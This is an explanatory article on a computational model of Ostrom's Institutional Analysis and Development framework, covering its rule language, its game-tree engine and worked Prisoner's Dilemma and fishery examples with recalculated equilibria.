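# The computational model of Ostrom's Institutional Analysis and Development framework by Montes, Osman and Sierra

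## What is Ostrom's framework, and why turn it into a program?

The computational model of the Institutional Analysis and Development (IAD) framework is software for predicting how a change in rules will affect what people or artificial agents do. Montes, Osman and Sierra presented it in *A computational model of Ostrom's Institutional Analysis and Development framework* (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2022). A user describes a social setting and its rules in a logical notation, the Action Situation Language (ASL). A game engine turns the description into a game in the mathematical sense, and the user applies game theory to forecast how the players would behave and what outcomes would result. The user can then add a rule, run the program again, and compare the forecasts. Montes, Osman and Sierra call this what-if analysis and intend it for communities that want to examine a regulation before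 adopting it.

The IAD framework is much older than the software. Its best-known author is Elinor Ostrom, the American political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences and died in 2012, although McGinnis, in *The IAD Framework in Action*, stresses how many collaborators shaped it. Much of Ostrom's work concerned why many shared resources, such as pastures and fisheries, last for very long periods. Garrett Hardin had argued in 1968 that the people who share them will exhaust them unless a central authority manages them or private owners divide them up. Ostrom showed that users can, in some circumstances, make and enforce rules that keep a resource going, and the IAD framework gave researchers a common vocabulary for comparing cases.

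Ostrom (2011), in *Background on the Institutional Analysis and Development Framework*, distinguished between frameworks, theories and models. A framework lists the elements that an analyst should look for in any institution. A theory picks out some of those elements and makes working assumptions about them. A model fixes precise assumptions about a few variables and derives precise predictions. Many theories, including game theory, fit the IAD framework, and many models fit each theory. A computer cannot run a list of elements, so Montes and colleagues had to add assumptions that Ostrom left open. Their program is one possible model compatible with the framework.

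### The parts of a social situation

The framework's basic unit is the action situation, the social setting in which participants hold positions, take actions and jointly produce outcomes. It can be a market, a legislature or a fishing ground. Ostrom placed three sets of variables outside it. Biophysical conditions are features of the physical setting, such as the terrain or where fish gather. Attributes of the community are facts about the people, such as their age, gender or group membership. The third set is rules, which Montes and colleagues concentrate on because a community can change them more readily than the other two. A fishing village can change who may fish and when by next season, but it cannot move its reef or alter the ages of its inhabitants in that time.

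These outside variables shape the situation, people interact in it, and outcomes follow. People judge the outcomes by criteria such as efficiency, equity or sustainability, and if they dislike them, they can change the rules. Ostrom treated rule-making as a separate action situation on a higher tier, called collective choice. Above that is a constitutional tier, where people decide who takes part in policymaking. The move from one tier to another can be hard to notice. For example, when a boss asks an employee about changing how they do a task and the two agree on a better way, they have moved from following rules to making them. The 2022 model covers the lowest, operational tier, where people act directly on each other and their surroundings.

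Ostrom identified seven components of an action situation, all of which are present in an election. The actors are the citizens who take part, and they fill positions such as voter and candidate. Each position allows certain actions. A voter, for example, may vote for one candidate or for none. The potential outcomes are the possible holders of the office. Each participant has some control over the outcome, though a single voter in a large electorate has little. Participants also have some information about the situation, for instance from opinion polls, and they face costs and benefits. Ostrom pointed out that game theorists construct formal games from these same elements, which makes automatically translating the framework into games a much more promising idea.

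Ostrom sorted rules by the component they affect, after seeing other scholars get stuck in endless cataloguing. This gives seven types of rules, which a researcher studying a fishery can turn into questions for the people who fish there.

| Rule type | Component it affects | Question to ask in a fishery |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Actors | Who may fish here: residents, permit holders, winners of a lottery? |
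| Position | Positions | How does an ordinary member become a guard or the chair of the committee? |
| Choice | Actions | What size of net must fishers use? |
| Scope | Potential outcomes | Which waters or species are off limits? |
| Aggregation | Control | Does a fisher need anyone's permission before a trip? |
| Information | Information | What must fishers make public, and what must they keep secret? |
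| Payoff | Costs and benefits | How large is the fine for a breach, and who imposes it? |

ASL has only four rule types: boundary, position, choice, and one named control. Control rules state the effects of actions, and users can also express outcomes and payoffs through them. ASL has no rule type for information.

Ostrom spoke of a configuration of rules because the effect of changing one may depend on the others. A limit on the size of nets does little where nobody inspects nets. With seven types of rule, there are soon too many combinations to judge by intuition, which is a fair argument for using a computer to work through them. But a program needs explicit statements, and Ostrom was interested in the rules people actually use, written down or not. Participants often do not think of these as rules, and Ostrom warned that finding them takes time on site and carefully chosen questions.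 *'Team-in-the-loop'* (Morgan, Hashem and colleagues, 2023), a study of how clinical teams in England and Wales might oversee AI systems, illustrates the difficulty. It describes formal rules, such as the named consultant responsible for each admitted patient, and others closer to habit, such as the way senior doctors question juniors about their recommendations. Someone would have to identify the less formal rules before a program could use them.

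### Four senses of "rule"

The everyday word "rule" is too broad for a programmer's purposes. Montes and colleagues distinguish four senses, following the philosopher Max Black. An instruction lists steps towards a result, as in an Ikea assembly guide. A precept guides conduct in general, like the five precepts of Buddhism. A regulation restricts what people do or gives them another option, such as a fishing community's limit on each member's catch. A physical principle is a law of nature, as when a dropped glass falls and most likely breaks.

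Only regulations and physical principles count as rules in the model. These determine the situation an agent faces, meaning which actions are open, what they lead to and what penalty may follow. Instructions and precepts are excluded because they advise an agent how to act in a situation that already exists. Montes, Osman and Sierra wanted to study how situations take shape, and they leave the choice of action to game theory. They acknowledge that ASL has no systematic way to express instructions or precepts.

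Montes and colleagues use the word "rule" more broadly than Ostrom, who defined rules as shared understandings about enforced prescriptions, that is, about what people must, must not or may do. That definition excludes scientific laws such as gravity, which in Ostrom's account determine the tree of actions and outcomes together with choice rules. Montes and colleagues call both rules and distinguish them by priority. A law of nature gets priority 0 and belongs to the default rules, which describe the situation before any regulation, while regulations made by people get higher priorities. Static features of a place, such as the location of the fishing spots, stay among the biophysical conditions.

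### Norms and games

The model joins two fields that had developed in parallel. One studies normative multi-agent systems, in which norms such as prohibitions and obligations coordinate a group of autonomous agents, often computer programs. For example, a warehouse operator might forbid its robots to enter an aisle that another robot occupies. Since the 1990s, researchers have studied how to design and represent such norms.

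Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. In its simplest model, the normal-form game, each player picks one action, and a table gives every player's payoff for each combination of actions. Montes and colleagues use the extensive-form game, which is a tree. Each branching point, or node, belongs to a player, and the branches leaving it are that player's possible actions. The payoffs are at the ends of the final branches.

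Suppose Alice and Bob leave the shore at the same moment, each heading for one of two fishing spots. One of them has to move first in the game tree, so let it be Alice. Bob then has two nodes, one for each choice Alice could have made, but he does not know which one he is at. Game theorists group these nodes into an information set, which is a set of nodes that the player cannot tell apart when moving and that offer the same actions. This allows a tree to represent simultaneous moves. If Alice and Bob meet at one spot and fight over it, the tree represents the luck in the outcome by a chance move, in which an artificial player called "nature" picks a branch with a fixed probability.

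Montes, Osman and Sierra prefer trees to tables mainly because of how they handle chance. If the fight is worth 5 to the winner and −6 to the loser, with even odds, a table would record only each fisher's average, 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × (−6) = −0.5. This doesn't show that one of them wins and the other gets hurt. The tree keeps both outcomes and their probabilities.

In full, an extensive-form game consists of:

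- a set of players *P*;
- a tree (*X*, *E*) of nodes and directed edges with a single root;
- a function *T* that assigns each node, except the final ones, to a player or to chance;
- a partition *W* of each player's nodes into information sets;
- the actions *A* available at each information set;
- a function *p* that gives the probabilities at chance nodes;
- a utility function *U* that gives every player a number at every final node.

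If every information set contains just one node, the game has perfect information, as chess does.

Montes and colleagues found no systematic way to turn rules into games. Researchers on norms studied the rules, while game theorists typically described the rules in prose, built the game, and then worked only with the game, so the rules "become irrelevant once the formal model has been built". Anyone who then wants to know what a new regulation would do has to build another game by hand. Ostrom, writing about policy analysis, had similarly observed that much theoretical work takes the structure of a situation as given, but an institutional analyst can also ask what produced it.

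### Why earlier tools fell short

Sue Crawford and Ostrom had already proposed a notation for rules in 1995, the Institutional Grammar, which splits a statement into five fields known by the acronym ADICO. In the sentence "Fishers must not use fine nets in the spawning season, or the association will fine them," the attributes (A) identify whom the rule concerns, the fishers. The deontic (D) is "must not", the aim (I) is the use of fine nets, the condition (C) is the spawning season, and the "or else" (O) is the fine. Without the fine, the statement is a norm, in the sense of a convention. If "must not" is also removed, it only describes a strategy that fishers follow.

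Ostrom derived some formal games from statements like these, but nobody automated the step, because ADICO was not a machine-readable language. A few researchers had used such statements in simulations, but they filled the fields from predefined lists and covered only common-pool resources. These are natural resources, such as fisheries and forests, that many people exploit and from which it is hard to exclude anyone.

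Later work has extended the grammar. *Institutional Grammar 2.0 Codebook* (2020) explains how to separate the outside circumstances that activate a statement from the constraints that apply within the action situation. *IG Parser* (2025) introduces a notation and accompanying software for putting institutional statements in a form that computers can process. The objection that the grammar is not machine-readable therefore still applies to the original five fields, but not to every later extension. But encoding a rule is a different task from working out the game that the rule creates.

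The closest predecessor was MAIA (Modelling Agent systems based on Institutional Analysis), which Amineh Ghorbani and colleagues published in 2013 with the same aim of making the IAD framework operational. A modeller enters a description in a web application, and the software generates an agent-based simulation, which shows what emerges from the actions of many simulated individuals. But the modeller must also write a criterion, specific to the case, by which the agents decide. In one MAIA model, of backyard electronic-waste recyclers in Bangalore, a boss who is hiring scores an adult applicant as skill × (1 − *r*) and a child as skill × *r*, where *r* is the boss's willingness to take risks. Above *r* = 0.5, the boss prefers a child to an equally skilled adult. A model of a fishery would need a different formula.

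Montes and colleagues separate building the game from predicting how its players will act. Their engine builds the game without assuming how players decide, and a user can then apply a general concept such as the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing theirs alone. The same concept can be applied to fishers and to voters, but Ostrom did not think one account of decision-making suited every setting. She held that the usual assumptions of complete information and maximization predict well in simple, competitive settings such as repeated auctions. For the uncertain and complex dilemmas at the centre of this research, she favoured bounded rationality, the view that people mean to act rationally but manage it only within limits. Users are free to plug in another account of decision-making, but somebody would have to write it, which would bring back part of MAIA's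 burden. The article's own examples all rely on Nash equilibria.

Computer scientists also had the Game Description Language, a machine-readable language they developed for programs that can play any game from a written description. In that language, the whole description counts as "the rules", so the parts that a community could change aren't marked separately. It also has no way to resolve a conflict between an old rule and a new one.

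Researchers have remained interested in connecting Ostrom's situations with games. *LLM-augmented empirical game theoretic simulation for social-ecological systems* (2025) discusses the action situation, using farmers who share a resource as its example, and a method that combines agent-based simulation with formal equilibrium analysis.

### Publication and authorship

*A Computational Model of the Institutional Analysis and Development Framework* (Montes, 2021), a single-author report dated 27 May 2021, first presented the model's language and engine. The report describes the work as the first attempt to turn the framework into a computational model for what-if analysis. Given MAIA, that claim holds only for the automatic construction of formal games from written rules. *Enabling Game-Theoretical Analysis of Social Rules* (Montes, Osman and Sierra, 2021), published in a conference volume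 the same year, gives a shorter account and refers readers to the May report for details.

Montes, Osman and Sierra submitted the full article to *Artificial Intelligence* in November 2021, and the journal put it online on 8 July 2022. They condensed it to five pages for the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in August 2023, under the title *A Computational Model of Ostrom's Institutional Analysis and Development Framework (Extended Abstract)*.

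## How does the program turn written rules into a game?

The user writes three text files in ASL, and the game engine turns them into a game tree. ASL is built on Prolog, a programming language in which the user states facts and if-then statements and the computer derives what follows from them. Prolog treats anything it cannot derive as false. If nothing in the files implies that Alice can sail to a fishing spot, she can't do so in the game, so the user has to explicitly permit even the most obvious actions.

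The three files match Ostrom's three sets of outside variables. `agents.pl` names the people who might take part and gives their attributes, for example `agent(alice)` and `age(alice,34)`. `states.pl` describes the surroundings, such as the fishing spots. It also contains statements of what is true at the start (`initially`), when the interaction stops (`terminal`) and which facts cannot hold together (`incompatible`), such as one boat being in two places. `rules.pl` contains the rules, which all have the same form:

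```
rule(Id, Type, Priority, if Condition then Consequence where Constraints).
```

The identifier names the action situation. The priority is a whole number, with 0 for default rules. The constraints restrict the rule, for instance to people over 18. Words that begin with a capital letter are variables, so `agent(Ag)` matches any agent.

| Type | "If" part | "Then" part | When the engine reads it |
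|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Someone is a listed agent | They participate | Once, before play |
| Position | They participate | They hold a role | Once, before play |
| Choice | They hold a role | They can take an action | At every new state |
| Control | One or more players take certain actions | New facts hold, with stated probabilities | After every combination of actions |

Boundary rules determine which agents become participants, position rules assign participants to roles, and choice rules determine which actions each role can take. A participant without a role can do nothing. Control rules replace Ostrom's aggregation, scope and payoff rules. For example, a fine is a control rule that lowers a player's payoff.

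Because ASL has no information rules, players know everything that happened earlier but not what others are doing at the same moment. A fishing association therefore couldn't use the model to compare publishing everyone's catch with keeping it secret. Montes and colleagues left information rules out because they expected such rules to make the games much more complex, and still listed them as a future extension in their 2023 summary.

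Another limitation is that participants and roles stay fixed once play begins, so a community cannot expel a member or promote a fisher to guard halfway through a game. Users can partly work around this because choice rules depend on the current facts. For example, a user could record that Alice has broken a rule and withdraw her actions from then on, though she would formally remain a participant.

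### The Prisoner's Dilemma in eight rules

Montes and colleagues introduce the language with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a standard game in which two players who cannot confer each choose to cooperate or defect. Each earns 6 if both cooperate and 3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 9 and the other earns 0. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In this version, Alice and Bob play three times and add up their earnings.

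The agents file just names the two players. The states file sets their payoffs and a round counter to 0, stops the game when the counter reaches 3, and allows only one counter value and one payoff per player at a time. The rules file has eight default rules. One boundary rule admits every agent, one position rule makes every participant a prisoner, and two choice rules let prisoners cooperate or defect. This is the choice rule for defecting:

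```
rule(ipd, choice, 0, if role(P,prisoner) then can(P,defect) where []).
```

The empty list at the end means that the rule applies in all circumstances. The other four rules are control rules. Here is one of them, with its variables renamed for readability:

```
rule(ipd, control, 0,
  if does(A,cooperate) and does(B,defect)
  then [payoff(A,NewA) and payoff(B,NewB) withProb 1]
  where [payoff(A,OldA), payoff(B,OldB), {NewA=OldA+0, NewB=OldB+9}]).
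```

When A cooperates and B defects, A's payoff stays the same and B's rises by 9, with certainty. Either player can be A, so this rule covers two of the four combinations of actions. Two similar rules cover mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and the last one advances the round counter.

With four combinations in each of three rounds, the tree has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 endings and 127 nodes in all. The endings have only 16 different pairs of total payoffs, but the tree keeps endings with the same payoffs separate because each represents a different history of play.

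### Conflicts between rules

To find which rules apply, the engine searches for sets of variable values that make a rule's condition and constraints true. A rule is active once for each such set, so the choice rule above is active twice, once for Alice and once for Bob. At each stage, the engine checks only rules of the type it needs.

For boundary, position and choice rules, the engine goes through the consequences of the active rules from highest to lowest priority. It accepts each consequence unless an earlier one has cancelled it. A tilde marks a cancellation, so if a rule of priority 1 has the consequence `~can(alice,defect)`, Alice loses the option to defect that the default rule gave her.

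The user also sets a threshold, and the engine ignores all rules whose priority number is above it. One file can therefore hold the default situation and several proposals, and the user can switch between them by changing the threshold. But a threshold of 2 also includes the rules of priority 1, so if two proposals are alternatives, the second has to undo the first explicitly. Montes and colleagues had to do this in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where their second proposal begins by restoring an option that the first removes. This would get awkward for a community with ten competing proposals.

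Priorities do not help when two contradictory rules have the same one. Suppose one boundary rule of priority 1 admits everyone over 18 and another, also of priority 1, excludes them. The engine breaks the tie arbitrarily, and whichever rule comes first in the sorted list determines whether they can play. The forecast could then depend on the order of two lines in a file. The published algorithm does not check for such pairs, so users must avoid them themselves. Montes and colleagues suggest automatic verification of descriptions as future work. I expect this problem to matter in practice, because people sometimes write contradictory bylaws.

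### The effects of actions

Control rules take more work, because actions can have random effects and several rules can apply to the same actions. The engine starts with an empty description of the next state and gives it probability 1. It then goes through the active control rules in order of priority and adds their consequences. When a rule has two possible consequences, the engine splits the description in two and multiplies the probability of each copy by the probability of its consequence.

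Suppose that, under separate rules, Alice's boat reaches its spot with probability 0.9 and Bob's with probability 0.8. The engine multiplies the probabilities to get four possible next states: both arrive (0.72), only Alice does (0.18), only Bob does (0.08), or neither does (0.02). This treats the two events as independent. If a storm would stop both boats, the user has to write one joint rule instead. The probabilities within each rule must add up to 1, or the engine reports an error.

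Before adding a rule's consequences, the engine checks them against the facts that higher-priority rules have already established. If any consequence clashes with those facts, the engine drops the whole rule, because dropping only some of the alternatives would leave probabilities that no longer add up to 1. Unrelated effects are therefore safer in separate rules. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the round counter has its own rule, so a new regulation can replace the payoffs for mutual defection without stopping the counter.

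The engine must also work out what stays the same. When Bob moves to another spot, Alice stays where she is, but this does not follow logically from a statement about Bob. AI researchers call the problem of describing what an action changes without listing everything it doesn't change the frame problem. The engine solves it by copying every old fact that is compatible with the new ones into the new state. Alice's old payoff of 0 is incompatible with her new payoff of 9, so the engine drops it.

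This keeps the rules short but makes the `incompatible` statements essential. If the user forgot the one about payoffs, Alice would have payoffs of 0 and 9 at once. In their 2021 conference paper, Montes and colleagues contrast this with MA-PDDL, a language for planning the actions of several agents, in which whoever writes an action specifies which facts it removes.

### Building the tree

The engine builds the tree in pieces called game rounds, in which each player acts at most once:

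1. It reads the boundary and position rules to find the participants and their roles, and attaches the initial facts to the root of the tree.
2. It reads the choice rules to find who can act and how. It adds one level of branches for each of these players and groups each player's nodes into a single information set, so that nobody knows what the others are choosing.
3. For each combination of actions, it reads the control rules and attaches the resulting facts to the end of the branch. If the result is random, it adds a chance move with one branch for each possible state.
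4. It treats each new endpoint as the root of another round and repeats steps 2 and 3 until a stopping condition holds.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the first round has one node for Alice, two for Bob and four endpoints. Each endpoint starts a second round, and each of the 16 endpoints of those rounds starts a third, which makes 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 rounds. The user can also cap the number of rounds in case some branch never meets a stopping condition. A cap can end the game too early, and the payoffs at that point may be misleading.

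The program builds the tree without utilities, and the user adds them afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this means copying the payoff facts at each ending. A user who thought that Alice also cared about equality could calculate her utility differently from the same facts without rebuilding the tree.

In the software, a Prolog script interprets the rules and a Python script assembles the tree. According to AI4Europe's *ngames*, the catalogue entry for the released library, a user needs Python 3, SWI-Prolog and a package that connects them. A single command then builds the game, and the user can optionally set the priority threshold and the maximum number of rounds.

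### Which games can ASL describe?

Montes and colleagues define a game round as an extensive-form game that meets four conditions:

- it does not begin with a chance move;
- each player has at most one information set;
- all nodes in an information set are equally far from the root;
- chance moves lead only to final nodes.

Their equivalence theorem states that an extensive-form game is a chain of game rounds if and only if some ASL description produces it. Chess is a long chain of such rounds, with one player moving at a time. ASL cannot produce games in which players stay ignorant of something from one round to the next, such as poker, where players don't know each other's cards, or a fishery where Bob never learns whether Alice fished last night.

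One direction of the proof is straightforward, since the engine only produces chains of game rounds. For the other direction, Montes, Osman and Sierra give a recipe for describing any such chain. It gives each player a separate role and each state a single fact, then adds a choice rule for every available action and a control rule for every combination of actions. They ran the program on examples to show that the recipe works for a single round, then extended the result to longer games by induction. Successful runs are good evidence that the recipe works, but they cannot prove it for every possible round.

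The theorem needs a further condition, which the article mentions only in its commentary, that every player in a round must move on every path. Suppose Alice can stay at home, which ends the game, or go to one of two spots, after which Bob must act without knowing which spot she chose. This tree meets all four conditions, but the engine cannot produce it exactly, because it gives Bob a move even after Alice stays at home. This matters little in practice, since a user can give Bob's extra move no effect.

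### The cost of larger games

The time needed to build a game grows exponentially with the number of players and rounds. Montes and colleagues give this worst-case bound, here with simplified symbols:

```
R^((m+1)·n) · C^((m+1)·K) · (C·L + F)
```

*R* is the number of choice rules, which stands in for the number of actions open to each player. The number of agents is *n*, and the maximum number of rounds is *m*. *K* is the number of control rules, *C* is the largest number of alternative consequences in any one control rule, and *L* is the largest number of facts in any one consequence. *F* is the number of facts that describe a state.

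For the Prisoner's Dilemma this comes to 5 × 2⁸, or 1,280. Doubling the agents to four, with everything else fixed, gives 5 × 2¹⁶, or 327,680, which is 256 times as much. These numbers measure growth in the amount of work, not running times. The tree also grows quickly. If each player has two actions, three rounds have 64 possible endings with two players and 4,096 with four.

The bound can greatly overstate the effect of chance. If mutual defection had two random results instead of one, the second factor would rise from 1 to 65,536, but the tree would grow only from 64 endings to 125. Rounds at the same depth do not depend on each other, so several processors can work on them at the same time. With at least 16 processors, the figure for the two-player example falls to 5 × 2², or 20. This saves time, but the tree needs just as much memory.

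### Comparison with the Game Description Language

The Game Description Language (GDL) also describes games through logical statements, and parts of it closely resemble ASL. Its `legal` statements correspond to choice rules and its `next` statements to control rules. But GDL has a single keyword, `role`, where ASL distinguishes agents, participants and roles. GDL also lacks rule priorities, so a new `legal` statement can only make more moves legal, and banning a move requires rewriting the statements that allow it. In ASL, the user can ban a move by adding a rule of higher priority, and can switch that rule off again with the threshold.

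GDL also requires people who write game descriptions to restate the facts that do not change. In *Representing and Reasoning About the Rules of General Games With Imperfect Information*, Schiffel and Thielscher (2014) describe the Monty Hall game, in which a contestant guesses which of three doors hides a car. One of their statements only keeps the car behind its door from one step to the next. Such statements are easy to get wrong. In the GDL version of the Prisoner's Dilemma that Montes and colleagues print for comparison, mutual cooperation updates only Alice's payoff, and Bob's disappears.

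GDL can represent players' information better than ASL can. Schiffel and Thielscher present an extended version, GDL-II, with a keyword `sees` that specifies what each player observes. ASL cannot express, for example, that the Monty Hall contestant sees which door the host opens but not where the car is. GDL-II can describe any finite extensive-form game in which players remember what they have seen and done. However, its random moves are all equally likely, so a coin that lands heads a third of the time needs three moves, two of which mean tails. In ASL, the user writes the probability directly. GDL-II would describe a fishery whose members hide their catches more faithfully, but the user would have to revise the description by hand each time the rules changed.

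## What does the model predict when the rules change?

Once the engine has built a game tree, the user gives each player a utility at every ending and solves the game from the end backwards, a method called backward induction. Montes and colleagues supply a program for this with their software. It works as follows:

1. Take the game rounds at the end of the tree. Average over any chance moves, so that each round becomes a small table of actions and expected utilities.
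2. Find a Nash equilibrium of each table. It may be mixed, meaning that a player picks between actions at random with fixed probabilities.
3. Replace each of these rounds with a single ending, whose utilities are what the players expect from that equilibrium.
4. Repeat until the first round is solved.
5. Multiply the probabilities along each path to get the probability of every ending.

The user then chooses a measure of what the community cares about, gives each ending a value *f*, and averages:

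```
expected value = sum over all endings of (probability × f)
```

If *f* is 1 for endings with a fight and 0 for the rest, its expected value is the probability of a fight. A community could also measure total earnings, or the earnings of whoever earns least.

Solving the game round by round, by backward induction, saves much computation. In the three-round Prisoner's Dilemma, each player has 21 information sets with two actions at each, and so has 2²¹ complete plans, or about 2.1 million. A single table for the whole game would need a row for each of Alice's plans and a column for each of Bob's. Backward induction needs only 21 two-by-two tables.

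The result is also a subgame perfect equilibrium, which means the strategies remain an equilibrium from every later round onwards, even in rounds the players do not expect to reach. This requirement excludes threats that a player would not want to carry out.

### Three rule sets for the Prisoner's Dilemma

Under the default rules, defecting gives a player a higher payoff in the last round. Earlier moves can't change that, so the same reasoning applies to the second round and then to the first. Both players defect in all three rounds and get 9 each, whereas full cooperation would have given them 18 each.

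Montes and colleagues first try a regulation that bans defecting three times in a row, so a player who has just defected twice must cooperate. The forecast rises to 12 for each player, and the calculation is short enough to do by hand.

In the last round, everyone who is allowed to defect does. Suppose both players defected in the first round. If both defect again in the second, they earn 3 each, and then 6 each in the last round because both must cooperate. If both cooperate in the second round, they earn 6 each and then 3 each. If only one defects, that player earns 9 and then 0, while the other earns 0 and then 9. Each player earns 9 over the last two rounds in every case, so neither has a reason to prefer either action.

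If both cooperated in the first round, the ban cannot affect them in the time left, so they defect twice and earn 6 each. If only Alice defected, Bob does best by defecting in both remaining rounds, which earns him 12. Alice gets 3 whatever she does in the second round. Adding the first round's earnings gives the same total every time:

| First round (Alice, Bob) | Earned in first round | Earned in last two rounds | Total |
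|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 6, 6 | 6, 6 | 12, 12 |
| Cooperate, defect | 0, 9 | 12, 3 | 12, 12 |
| Defect, cooperate | 9, 0 | 3, 12 | 12, 12 |
| Defect, defect | 3, 3 | 9, 9 | 12, 12 |

With these payoffs, cooperating lowers a player's own earnings by 3 and raises the other player's by 6, whatever the other does. The ban forces each player to cooperate at least once in three rounds, and neither cooperates more than that. Each therefore earns 9 − 3 + 6 = 12, no matter when they cooperate.

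Montes and colleagues report an equilibrium in which both players cooperate in the first round with probability 1/2. Any other pair of first-round probabilities is also an equilibrium, including certain cooperation and certain defection. The theory supports only the prediction that each player will cooperate once at some point. A community that read the published strategies literally might instead expect the ban to get half its members cooperating from the start.

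By the same reasoning, a stricter rule that bans defecting twice in a row would achieve nothing more over three rounds. The players would defect, cooperate and defect again, and still earn 12 each.

The other regulation lifts the ban and changes what happens when both players defect. A fair coin now decides which of them gets 9 and which gets 0. Montes and colleagues illustrate this with two competing countries that both keep polluting. Extreme weather then wrecks the infrastructure of one of them, and the other profits by selling it goods at higher prices. (By their own convention, the weather would belong in the default rules, but a community could also adopt such a lottery deliberately.)

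Mutual defection is now worth 4.5 on average instead of 3, so both players go back to defecting every time. The published results cover only two rounds, to keep the tree readable. Over both rounds, there is a 1/2 probability that one player gets 18 and the other nothing. Otherwise, they get 9 each.

Over three rounds, the coin would give each player 13.5 on average, more than the 12 under the ban, even though nobody cooperates. But in a quarter of cases one player would take all 27 points, and across all cases the player who did worse would average only 6.75. The software can calculate both measures, but the community has to decide whether it cares more about the total, which favors the coin, or about its worst-off member, which favors the ban.

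### The fishing game under the default rules

The most detailed example comes from a 1994 book by Ostrom, Roy Gardner and James Walker. Alice and Bob each leave the shore for one of two fishing spots, worth 10 and 5. If they choose different spots, the game ends. If they meet, each decides whether to stay or leave for the other spot. If both stay or both leave, they meet again and fight. The winner keeps the spot and the loser gets −6. Moving from one spot to the other reduces a player's payoff by 2.

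A fisher's chance of winning a fight is their share of the pair's combined strength. Montes (2021), in *A Computational Model of the IAD Framework*, gives Alice a strength of 5 and Bob a strength of 3, so Alice should win 5/8 of their fights. The code in that report assigns these probabilities to losing, which would favour the weaker fisher, but the journal version assigns them to winning.

Montes and colleagues describe the forecast for the default rules in two ways. In the journal article, they predict violence in "over 50% of the paths of play", which could mean a share of the tree's branches. In their 2023 summary, they write that violence happens about 50% of the times the interaction takes place, which is a probability. The article's appendix supports the second reading, because the endings with a fight have a total probability of 0.51 but make up 8 of the 14 endings, or 57%.

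The probability itself does not survive a check, however. Suppose that the fishers have met at the better spot, and let *p* be a fisher's chance of winning. Against a rival who stays, staying is worth 10*p* − 6(1 − *p*), or 16*p* − 6. Leaving is worth 5 − 2 = 3. Staying therefore pays only if *p* is above 9/16, or 0.5625. Alice's chance is 0.625 and Bob's is 0.375, so Alice should stay and Bob should not. The full table, with Alice's utility first, is:

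| | Bob stays | Bob leaves |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice stays** | 4, 0 | 10, 3 |
| **Alice leaves** | 3, 10 | −1.125, −3.875 |

Alice does better by staying, whatever Bob does. Bob knows this, so he leaves and gets 3 instead of 0. This is the only equilibrium, and nobody fights.

Montes and colleagues report strategies in which Alice stays with probability 0.82 and Bob always stays. These strategies are not an equilibrium, because Alice could raise her expected utility from 3.82 to 4 by always staying. If she did, Bob would want to leave.

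The most likely cause is the numerical solver. It looks for strategies that minimise the players' incentive to deviate, which is zero at a true equilibrium. At the reported strategies the incentive is small but not zero, and slight adjustments do not reduce it, because Bob gains from leaving once Alice stays much more often. A solver can get stuck at such a point. The reported 0.82 is also almost exactly the probability at which Bob would be indifferent between staying and leaving.

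The error affects the predicted choices at the start of the game. In the correct solution, a meeting at the better spot gives Alice 10 and Bob 3. Alice therefore gets 10 by going there, whatever Bob does, and would get at most 8 at the lesser spot. Bob gets 3 by following her and 5 by going to the lesser spot. So Alice takes the better spot, Bob takes the other, and they never meet. With the published strengths and utilities, the probability of violence under the default rules should be 0, not 0.51.

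Backward induction also excludes threats that a player would not carry out. Bob could threaten to stay at the better spot and fight whoever comes. If Alice believed him, she would go to the lesser spot, which is worth 5 to her, while a fight is worth 4. These strategies form a Nash equilibrium of the whole game, in which Bob gets the better spot. The equilibrium is not subgame perfect, because if Alice went to the better spot anyway, Bob would do better to leave. If they met every morning, Bob might fight once or twice to build a reputation, but a model of a single morning cannot capture this.

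Violence can appear in equilibrium when the fishers are more evenly matched. If each wins half the fights, neither reaches the 9/16 threshold, and both would rather leave than fight a rival who stays. In one equilibrium, both choose at random at every stage and end up fighting about 51% of the time. In another, Alice goes to the better spot and Bob to the lesser one, and they never fight. Both equilibria arise from the same rules and utilities, so the forecast depends on which one the solver finds.

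### Two ways of allocating the spots

Montes and colleagues compare the default situation with two sets of regulations from the 1994 book. Under first-in-time, first-in-right, fishers who head for the same spot race to it. The winner has to stay and the loser has to leave, so they cannot fight. A fisher's chance of winning is their share of the pair's combined speed. In their example, Alice has a speed of 5 and Bob has a speed of 8, so Bob wins with probability 8/13, or about 62%.

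A fisher who wins with probability *r* can expect 10*r* + 3(1 − *r*), or 3 + 7*r*, from racing to the better spot, and 5 from going straight to the lesser one. Racing is the better choice if *r* is above 2/7. This is true for both fishers, so both race, which agrees with the published result. Alice expects about 5.7 and Bob about 7.3. Their total is 13 instead of the 15 they could have had by going to different spots, because the loser always has to make an extra trip.

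Under first-to-announce, first-in-right, one randomly chosen fisher also becomes the announcer. Nobody may leave the shore until the announcer has named a spot. If both fishers then go to that spot, the announcer always gets there first. If the announcer goes elsewhere and meets the other fisher there, the ordinary race determines who arrives first.

In the published game, Bob is the announcer. He names the better spot and goes there, and Alice goes to the lesser one because following him would reduce her expected payoff from 5 to 3. Bob gains nothing by lying. If he named the lesser spot, Alice would head for the better one, and his best option would be to race her there for an expected 7.3 instead of a certain 10. Montes and colleagues conclude that the scheme encourages honest announcements and prevents competition, and the hand calculation supports this.

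The published tree covers only one result of the draw. The program picks the announcer when it assigns roles, before it builds the tree, so the draw does not appear as a chance move. Another run might make Alice the announcer, and she would then get 10 and Bob 5. To judge the regulation as a whole, a user has to average the payoffs from the two games, which gives each fisher 7.5.

| Rules | Chance of a fight | Alice expects | Bob expects |
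|---|---|---|---|
| Default, with the published strategies | 0.51 | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| Default, solved exactly | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| First-in-time | 0 | 5.7 | 7.3 |
| First-to-announce, averaged over the draw | 0 | 7.5 | 7.5 |

The difference between the first two rows would change the debate in the village. *Rules and Games* (Gardner and Ostrom, 1991) treats rule reform as a move to a Pareto-improved equilibrium, one in which somebody gains and nobody loses. Both schemes easily pass this test against the published default forecast but fail it against the exact solution, because Alice loses the advantage that her strength gave her. In that case, she would have good reason to vote against either scheme, and the villagers would be arguing about who gets the better spot rather than about violence. If they had to choose between the two schemes, though, both fishers would prefer the announcer, at least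 before the draw.

### How much depends on the assumptions

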